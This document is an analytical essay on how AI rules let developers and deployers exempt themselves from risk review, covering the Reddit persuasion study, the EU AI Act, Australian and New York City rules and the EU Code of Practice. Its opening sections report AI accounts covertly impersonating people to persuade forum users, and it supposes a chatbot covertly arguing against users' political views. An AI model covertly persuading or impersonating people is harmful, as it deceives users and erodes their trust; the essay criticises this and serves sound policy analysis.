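Whether the Reddit study passes the everyday-risk test depends partly on the baseline. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study by that test, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But people often share them on Reddit. Someone who opens a thread about sexual violence there may well read a survivor's story, and some of those stories may be false. A reviewer who used ordinary life on Reddit as the baseline could therefore pass a comment that Hurst would not.

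The researchers called their accounts' 10 to 15 comments a day negligible next to the forum's 7,000. This comparison shows that the accounts produced little of the forum's discussion, but it doesn't measure the risk to a rape survivor who confided in one of them.

Nobody measured the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people through deception is "not 'low risk'" and that the forum's reaction showed the manipulation had caused harm. The reaction is good evidence of distress and anger, but not of trauma.

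Later evidence suggests that covert AI persuasion may have little effect on people's opinions. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. But unlike the people on r/changemyview, Kalla's participants had not gone looking for counterarguments.

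The comments also harmed people who never read them. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists harm to the groups that the accounts impersonated, to the forum as a place for civil debate, and to public trust in science. A test that considers only the risk to each participant omits all of these harms.

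### Deception as a separate wrong

Even if none of the comments had upset or misled anyone in a lasting way, many people would still think the researchers had wronged the forum's members, who had joined on the understanding that they were talking to human beings. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Washington Post that informed consent matters "because it underpins respect for persons". She accepts that the high social value of a study can sometimes justify deception, but that value isn't part of the everyday-risk test.

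If the test measured the harm of deception only by the distress people feel when they discover it, it would reward secrecy. The members of r/changemyview were upset because they found out, so a reviewer who counted only distress would have advised the researchers never to tell them.

Hurst considers these questions separately. After considering everyday risk, she would ask whether any other method could answer the research question, whether the knowledge was worth waiving consent, and whether the researchers would tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also require the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils, and the moderators said they would have refused.

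The Zurich researchers argued that they had no other method, because people who know about an experiment behave differently from people facing a covert manipulator. Kalla's results give this some support, since covert and open persuasion had very different effects. But researchers can learn a lot without entering a forum that bans AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations arranged for the study, and found AI reliably more persuasive. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview without experimenting on its members.

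How serious a deception is depends on what people had reason to expect. Facebook's users could have known that an algorithm chose their posts, although few would have expected it to target their mood. On Reddit, the researchers broke the users' explicit rule and used accounts that lied to individual people. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal". Social media users also seem to care about transparency for its own sake. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of them chose it as the most important factor in judging experiments on social media, more than chose any other factor, including the experiment's effect.

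An AI update could raise the same problem. If a company made its chatbot argue covertly against users' views on taxation, each user's opinion might shift no more than it would in an ordinary week of advertisements and conversations with relatives. The update could then pass an everyday-risk test, even though a 1-point shift among hundreds of millions of people could decide an election. The company would also have deceived its users, even if no one's opinion changed.

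## The EU AI Act's exemption for systems without significant risk

Defenders of the Facebook and Reddit experiments compared their risks with those of ordinary life online. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, doesn't require anyone to compare a system's risks with those of ordinary life or any other baseline. It lists the uses of AI that need close scrutiny, and Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the rules if it poses no "significant risk of harm". In practice, whether a system qualifies depends on the job it does, even though the wording sounds like an everyday-risk test.

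### What "minimal risk" means in the Act

Summaries of the Act, such as the European Commission's *AI Act* page, usually show a pyramid of four risk levels. The top level covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, and the third covers "limited risk" systems such as chatbots, whose makers mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The lowest level is "minimal or no risk".

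*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German startups, defines low-risk systems as all those that fall into none of the other categories. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the lowest level as "not regulated". A spam filter belongs there because no list mentions spam filters, and nobody has compared its risks with those of daily life. The Act's minimal-risk label is therefore unrelated to the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk, which requires that comparison.

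The difference matters for products like the companion chatbot for isolated teenagers. Companionship isn't among the high-risk uses. Unless the chatbot manipulated its users in a way the Act bans, or read emotions from their voices or faces, its maker would probably have to do little more than disclose that it was an AI. That would be so even if an update caused far more distress than an ordinary adolescence does. (Separate rules cover the general-purpose model that such a chatbot runs on.)

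### The four ways out of the high-risk list

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under existing EU safety law. It also classifies a system as high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III.

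Under *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, a system with a use on the Act's high-risk list isn't classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies for this exemption if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

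| What the system is for | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Making a finished document sound more professional | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
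| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without changing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging marks that depart from a teacher's usual grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

In the Commission's reading, a system that meets one of these conditions counts as posing no significant risk, even if some risks remain. There is "no separate or independent assessment" of how risky it is. The exemption depends on how close the system comes to making the decision rather than on how serious the decision is. The Commission considers dismissal the most far-reaching decision an employer can make, yet a tool that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire can still qualify.

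The exemption can also leave out harmless systems. The preamble gives two reasons why a listed system might be harmless: it may not materially influence decisions, or it may not do substantial harm. The four conditions for exemption mostly reflect the first reason. A system that makes a trivial decision entirely by itself may therefore not qualify, although an everyday-risk test would probably exempt it.

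A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

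The Commission also says that a company can't exempt a system merely by requiring a person to sign off on its output. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules doesn't exempt it either, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influenced a decision. The same applies to groups of AI agents that work together.

### How a company exempts itself

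The provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, decides whether the system qualifies, and no authority has to approve the decision. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must record the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't involve profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Neither the provider nor the organisations that use the system then have to follow the high-risk rules, such as those on risk management, data governance and human oversight.

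The exemption can save providers a lot of money. A 2021 study for the Commission, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year making one product comply with the Act. Writing a short assessment costs far less, so providers have a strong incentive to find a condition that fits.

The AI Act relies on later checks to discourage providers from misclassifying their own systems. According to the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities can examine a classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and require corrective action. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Article 99 of the 2024 text sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties.

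An honest mistake should therefore lead to an order rather than a fine. But authorities may struggle to prove dishonesty, because words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" are vague enough for a company to argue that it acted in good faith.

A provider can also avoid the whole procedure by deciding that its system falls outside Annex III. The duties to document and register apply only to providers that accept that their system has a listed use, so a provider that decides otherwise leaves no record for an authority to check. The European Commission tries to limit this by judging a system's intended purpose from the provider's sales material and technical documents as well as its instructions. A clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses won't help a company whose advertising promotes them.

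### The dispute over registration

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have dropped the registration requirement for systems that providers had themselves exempted. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both restored the requirement, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final law kept registration but simplified the information that providers must submit. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

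The Commission's proposal has some merit, because registration takes time and a database full of interview schedulers and translation tools may do little to help an authority find dangerous systems. Without registration, though, an authority could request an assessment only if it already knew that the system existed. A mistaken exemption could then go unnoticed for years, as it can in US research. A register also lets employers and other buyers check a provider's claim before they buy. It would also show how many providers rely on each condition, which could be a first clue to which condition is easiest to interpret too broadly.

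The same law postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament. The rules won't apply to systems already on the market by a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since the rules for Annex III don't yet apply, there is no record of how often companies misuse the exemption or how strictly authorities police it.

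### How clear the categories are

Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with a full list of practical examples. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that a consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In early December the guidelines were apparently still a draft. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

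The best-known figures on how clear the Act's risk categories are predate its final text. In March 2023, researchers classified 106 business AI systems for appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), using the drafts then under negotiation. They considered 19 systems (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. They couldn't tell whether the other 42 (40%) were high-risk.

The uncertainty varied greatly between fields. Nine of the ten human-resources tools were high-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance tools were unclear. appliedAI promotes the use of AI in business and argued that unclear categories discourage investment, so it had some interest in finding them. But it listed the phrases that caused the uncertainty, and several were vague. For example, it was unclear whether a company acts "on behalf of" the police when the law requires it to look for money laundering.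 Guidance can resolve at least some of these cases. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a company acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk as a law-enforcement tool.

appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemption, so the analysis can't show how clear the exemption's four conditions are.

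The institute's newer study used the final text of the Act. Five language models voted on the category of each of 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups, and human experts checked the results. The researchers couldn't classify 69 of the startups (11%), in some cases because they lacked facts about the product. For example, the category of a tool that predicts battery failures depended on whether it performed a safety function, which wasn't clear from the public description. Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25%) had at least one high-risk use.

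The first study counted individual systems and the second counted companies by their riskiest product, so the fall from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the law had become much clearer. The experts in the second study also started from the models' answers and settled disagreements by discussion, so it's unclear how often they would have agreed independently. They left out Article 6(3) because there was no guidance on it at the time.

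### A CV tool that starts as preparation

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs. It describes the tool as preparatory: the software extracts each applicant's degrees, jobs and skills and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission exempts a tool like this in its draft guidelines because it has a limited function and no material effect on who is hired. (The draft calls the task "narrow procedural" but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, so the Commission may find the two hard to tell apart as well.)

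Six months later, the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant fits the job, so the tool now evaluates people. The Commission treats scores, rankings and shortlists as high-risk even when a recruiter can overrule them, because they influence who gets an interview. The score is probably also profiling, since it rates a particular person's suitability for the work. If so, no condition could exempt the tool, and the company would have to meet the high-risk rules before selling the new version.

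A tool that falls between these two versions is harder to classify. Suppose 400 people apply, and a recruiter searches the database for "project manager" and reads the first 20 results. If the tool lists results alphabetically, it still looks like the exempt database. If it lists the closest matches first, it gives some applicants priority, which the Commission counts as evaluation, and the recruiter may never see most of the others. But the company has not added a score and can still call the feature a search.

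Another of the Commission's examples makes the distinction even harder to draw. It describes a high-risk tool that searches online profiles and a recruitment agency's CV database for criteria recruiters have chosen, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a list.

Even the original version can affect who is hired. If it fails to recognise degrees from Nigerian universities, a recruiter who searches for graduates won't find people with those degrees. The Commission considers sorting degrees into standard categories a preparatory task, as long as the tool doesn't judge their value. None of the four conditions concerns accuracy, so the tool could probably qualify even if it often made this mistake.

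An employer might also use the exempt version to reject everyone whose CV lacks a certain keyword. The provider's classification depends on the use it intends, not on misuse by its customers. An employer that changes the intended purpose and thereby makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission. However, a manager typing into a search box may not realise that this has happened. (New York City's law on hiring tools makes employers responsible for such questions from the start.)

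### A list of functions or a comparison with everyday risk

For most products, a list of functions gives a more predictable answer than an everyday-risk test. A developer knows whether its tool will rank job applicants. A reviewer using an everyday-risk test would need a figure for how much harm ordinary hiring does, and even the published figures for car trips are unreliable.

The everyday baseline is also a poor guide when the harm is discrimination. Recruiters already treat some applicants unfairly, so a tool that discriminated no more than the average recruiter would pass. If thousands of employers then bought it, the same applicants could be turned down by all of them.

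The list still leaves some cases unclear. In the Commission's draft, a tool that writes job descriptions from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, while one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. Few people would guess this from the words "narrow procedural task", but once the Commission publishes both examples, developers can see which one their product resembles. Examples of everyday risks are less useful, because comparing a tool to them also requires judging how likely the harm is and how often people encounter it in daily life. Authorities might still disagree about the same tool, as the review-board chairs did about the same procedures.

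Companies can game either kind of rule. Under a list, they can describe a ranking tool as a search engine or redesign it until it just fits a condition. Under an everyday-risk test, they can choose a dangerous activity as the baseline or a unit of time that makes the risk look small. A false description is usually easier to expose, because an inspector can run the software and see whether it ranks applicants. Checking a risk estimate takes data that often only the company has.

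The list's main weakness is that it leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. The Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. In an asylum case, a mistranslated date could make a truthful account look inconsistent, and the same fault could affect thousands of applicants. An everyday-risk test would at least require someone to consider that harm.

A list can also become outdated. The Commission must review the high-risk uses every year, and it can add uses or change the four conditions. It may add or loosen a condition only if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people. But such evidence may be slow to arrive, because the high-risk rules on product monitoring don't apply to providers of exempt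 systems.

A law could combine the two approaches, as the 2026 amendments do for AI in regulated products. Under the amended Article 6, systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation aren't safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(3) has no equivalent rule for Annex III. Adding one could deny the exemption to a translation tool whose errors might send a refugee back to danger. Companies and authorities would again face the difficulties of estimating risk, but the estimate could only take an exemption away.

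## Exemptions that deployers grant themselves in Australia and New York City

In the Australian government and in New York City, the organisation that uses an AI system decides whether the system qualifies for an exemption, whereas under the EU AI Act the developer makes the first decision. A department or an employer often knows better than a developer how a tool will affect the people it serves or hires, but it also avoids having to carry out or pay for a review if it decides that the tool is exempt.

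### Australia's threshold assessment

Australian Government agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the impact of every AI use covered by the government's AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which publishes the policy, provides a twelve-section tool for this. An agency first decides whether the policy covers a use. According to the DTA's *Basic information*, the policy covers a use if, for example, it could cause "more than insignificant harm", would materially influence administrative decisions, or might expose the public to AI output that no person has checked. Incidental uses, such as grammar checks, usually aren't covered.

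For a covered use, an assessing officer completes the first four sections, called the threshold assessment. The officer estimates how likely and how serious each of eight kinds of risk would be, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to people or businesses, then reads a rating for each from a matrix. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, an officer who is unsure between two ratings should choose the higher.

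The matrix below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, the version of the tool that agencies piloted in 2024. The percentages come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, also written for the pilot.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
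| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The matrix rates only six of its 25 combinations of probability and severity as low. A major or severe harm never gets a low rating, however improbable, and even an insignificant harm gets a medium rating if its probability is above 60%. A test based on everyday risk could pass both kinds of harm, because ordinary life includes frequent bruises and very occasional fatal car crashes, but the matrix has no such baseline. Its lowest probability category, "rare", is also crude, since it covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in a billion.

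If all the risks are low, the assessing officer may recommend skipping the full assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an approving officer must then review the recommendation, confirm that the analysis supports it, and agree. The approving officer need not be independent of the project. The assessing officer may come from the team that wants the AI system, and the person accountable for the system may serve as either officer. Consulting outside experts is optional.

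### One chatbot with two ratings

Suppose a department that pays a family benefit wants a chatbot to answer enquiries from the public. Tests suggest that 2% of its answers will be wrong, and the department expects 5,000 enquiries a week. About one wrong answer in a hundred will cause somebody to miss a payment. (All these numbers are invented.)

An officer could rate the likelihood that a given enquiry goes wrong, which is 2%, or "rare". Or the officer could rate the likelihood that the problem occurs at all in the chatbot's first year. At 5,200 wrong answers a year, about 50 people will miss a payment, so the harm is "almost certain". The table gives plausible ratings under each approach for five of the eight risks. The other three could be low under both.

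| Risk | Counting each enquiry | Counting the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Rare and moderate: low | Almost certain and moderate: high |
| Poorer access to services | Unlikely and minor: low | Likely and moderate: medium |
| Unfair discrimination | Rare and minor: low | Possible and minor: medium |
| Loss of privacy | Unlikely and minor: low | Likely and minor: medium |
| Loss of public confidence | Unlikely and minor: low | Possible and moderate: medium |

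The chatbot is exempt from the full assessment under the first approach but not the second. Because its overall rating is high under the second approach, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires the department to put a board or senior executive in charge, report the chatbot to the agency and review it at least once a year.

The pilot's wording supports the yearly count, because it defines likelihood as the chance that a risk will occur "within the foreseeable future". But it doesn't specify how long that is, or whether harm to one person counts as the risk occurring. The rule about choosing the higher rating helps only an officer who notices the ambiguity. The review-board chairs who disagreed about allergy tests had no such rule, but most of them probably felt sure of their ratings, so it wouldn't have helped them.

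An officer will rate the privacy risk lower if they expect people to obey a warning not to type in personal details. The current tool limits this optimism by having officers rate "inherent" risk, which is the risk before the agency adds any new safeguards. But existing standard controls still count, so an officer could argue that the warning is one of them because the department puts it on all its web forms.

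### Safer designs and safer descriptions

A department that finds a medium or high risk can complete the full assessment, abandon the project, or "amend the scope, or function" until every risk is low.

That last option can do a lot of good. The department could restrict its chatbot to opening hours, office addresses and the names of forms, and pass questions about eligibility to staff. Nobody would then miss a payment because the chatbot gave a wrong answer about eligibility, and the department would have made the chatbot safer in order to avoid a long assessment.

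But the department could also leave the software unchanged and describe it as a "general information service" that is not intended for advice on individual circumstances. People would still ask whether they qualified, and the chatbot would still answer. An approving officer could check whether the software had changed by spending ten minutes asking it about eligibility. It would help if the officer also saw the original rating next to the amended one, since a chatbot whose rating fell from high to low between drafts deserves more questions than one rated low from the start.

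The pilot version also let officers amend "risk controls". Dropping those words makes sense because the rating now ignores new controls. Otherwise, a department could lower its own score by promising better monitoring.

The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies can also divide a general-purpose product such as Microsoft Copilot into separate uses and rate each one. This is reasonable for uses as different as meeting notes and benefit decisions, but less so when an agency splits a single decision into several steps that each look harmless. The European Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent that kind of splitting.

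### What the pilot found

Staff from 21 agencies volunteered to try the draft tool between September and November 2024. They reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended at the threshold stage, 14 went further, and the agencies didn't specify the type of the other seven. Only two uses had a high rating. None of the 14 longer assessments were completed during the pilot.

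Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys. In almost two-thirds of them, respondents said the tool had identified risks that existing processes would have missed. Half reported that an approver had asked for more information before agreeing, so approval wasn't always automatic. In 41%, respondents said the assessment had led to changes in the project, though the published results don't separate changes to the software from changes to the paperwork.

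Rating the risks caused the most trouble. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses mentioned it as a difficult step. The agency thought the ratings had become more subjective because officers had to judge the safeguards as well as the risks, so it switched to inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards are taken into account.

The pilot examined how officers completed the assessments, not whether their answers were right. Nobody independently re-rated the 22 uses that stopped at the threshold. The agency acknowledges that officers unfamiliar with AI may have rated some risky uses as low risk, which would be one reason so few uses went further. Another reason is that agencies mostly volunteered simple projects. The pilot was also too short to test what happens when an approved system changes.

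New South Wales has since replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a procedure that sets the level of oversight automatically, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. This should make officers more consistent, but an officer who answers one of the procedure's questions wrongly will still get the wrong level of oversight.

### How New York employers leave the scope of the law

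New York City's law on automated hiring tools, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, has no threshold assessment. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

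The auditor calculates the percentage of applicants of each sex and racial or ethnic group who advance, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its "impact ratio". In the city's example, 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants advance, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is about 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

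All this applies only if the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer does this by relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer combines a software score with years of experience and a writing test. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the software is the same and will still determine the outcome of many applications. Under the EU Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that scores applicants would be high-risk with either weighting. An employer whose recruiters weigh the criteria informally may not know whether the law covers it, and no regulator asks whether it does. An employer that decides it is outside the law doesn't have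 to record its reasons or register the tool.

### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job-seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

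The true rate among similar employers was probably lower than 5%, because the researchers sampled from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. On the other hand, the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Most employers on the list were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can infer little about shops and warehouses.

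Wright and colleagues explain why the data can't show that the 95% of employers without a visible audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, might use one in a way the definition exempts, or might have published an audit where nobody can find it. It might also be waiting for an auditor, unaware of the law, or hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether the employer has complied.

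Of the 267 employers in the sample with vacancies in New York, 14 had published audits. The compliance rate is unknown because the study doesn't establish how many of the 267 used a covered tool. If 40% did, only about one in eight of those employers had complied, but if 6% did, almost all of them had. The study can't rule out either figure.

The researchers also contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The replies show that employers readily reach this conclusion, but not how often they are right. Some companies posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them.

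The published audits reported few poor results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) believed that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that a published audit could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Employers with poor results therefore have a motive to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

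### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

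The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors had used. Although these violations were unproven, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

Both reviews covered only companies that had already published audits. A company that had wrongly exempted itself wouldn't have been among the 32, so neither review could measure how often this happens. The department told the state that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its review was unlikely to find any.

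The agency agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study would be most useful if it also counted the employers that use them.

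### High-impact uses in US federal agencies

US federal agencies also classify their own AI systems, but they have to publish the results. The White House budget office (OMB) set the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, its memorandum M-25-21. A use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, among other things. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to either stop these uses or add safeguards, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and a way to appeal. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial compilation by AI Analytics, 41 agencies reported 3,611 systems and classified 445 (12%) as high-impact.

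Some federal agencies met the risk management deadline by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and that the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system.

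These changes may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The Department of Energy didn't answer FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unclear. But a reporter could compare two versions of a public inventory and ask about the changes, which nobody can do when a New York employer lowers the weight of a score.

An agency can also request a waiver from its own chief AI officer if a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. It must report any waiver to OMB and publish it. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was for a document search tool that the Energy Department had already classified as not high-impact. Agencies may still be using systems without all the safeguards, because a system reclassified as not high-impact no longer needs a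 waiver.

### Safeguards on self-classification

Requiring written reasons is the safeguard that takes the least work. An Australian officer has to explain each rating, so an inspector can later compare the explanation with what the system does. A New York employer could similarly write a page giving the weight of each hiring criterion, and an inspector could check it against the employer's hiring records.

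A second approver can catch careless mistakes but is less likely to catch mistakes that favor the project, since both officials may want the same chatbot. Western Australia instead sends some projects to an outside advisory board. According to the WA Government, a project goes to the board if its remaining risk is mid-range or higher, or if it costs more than $5 million. The cost threshold is harder to avoid because an agency can understate a project's risk more easily than its budget.

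A public register, like the one the EU kept for exempt systems, lets people outside the organisation see that an exemption exists. Australian agencies keep internal registers of covered uses and share them with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, according to the APS Academy, so the public can't use them as FedScoop used the federal inventories. Registers can also be incomplete. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a further state audit in which this practice came up.

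Once a register exists, an outsider can check a small random sample of the exemptions. If a tenth of 1,000 exempt tools shouldn't have been exempt, a sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. But each tool would have only a 5% chance of inspection, so an employer that saved $20,000 by skipping an audit would still gain on average unless the fine exceeded $400,000. Wright and colleagues calculate that New York's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, which might be high enough if the city carried out inspections.

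For now, New York City has no list of exempt tools to sample from. Wright and colleagues would solve this by extending the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. That would remove most of the employer's discretion, but also the employer's incentive to rely less on the software. The city could instead keep the exemption and require employers who use it to register the tool.

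## Exempting a new model because it is no riskier than an older one

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable AI models can skip part of the safety assessment of a new model by showing that it is no riskier than an older one. They make this judgment themselves, as employers in New York do when they decide whether the city's hiring law covers a tool. US research rules use the risks of daily life as a baseline. An older model is a much easier baseline to use, because the developer can run the same tests on both models.

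### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

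Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company assesses a model fully before putting it on the market. It identifies what could go wrong, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

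Appendix 2 relaxes some of these requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the reference if it has gone through the full assessment, the company has judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. The company also needs enough information about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but presumes the same about a competitor's model only if the company has everything it would need to assess that model fully. Most companies will therefore probably use their own.

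A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also be a reference, even if it never went through the full assessment. The drafters may have had little choice, since no model could have completed the Code's process by the day the Code was published. According to the experts who led the drafting, the most advanced models on the EU market at that time included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an early release date doesn't make a model safe. The main remaining safeguard is that the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, and a company that had barely looked for such grounds could easily meet that condition.

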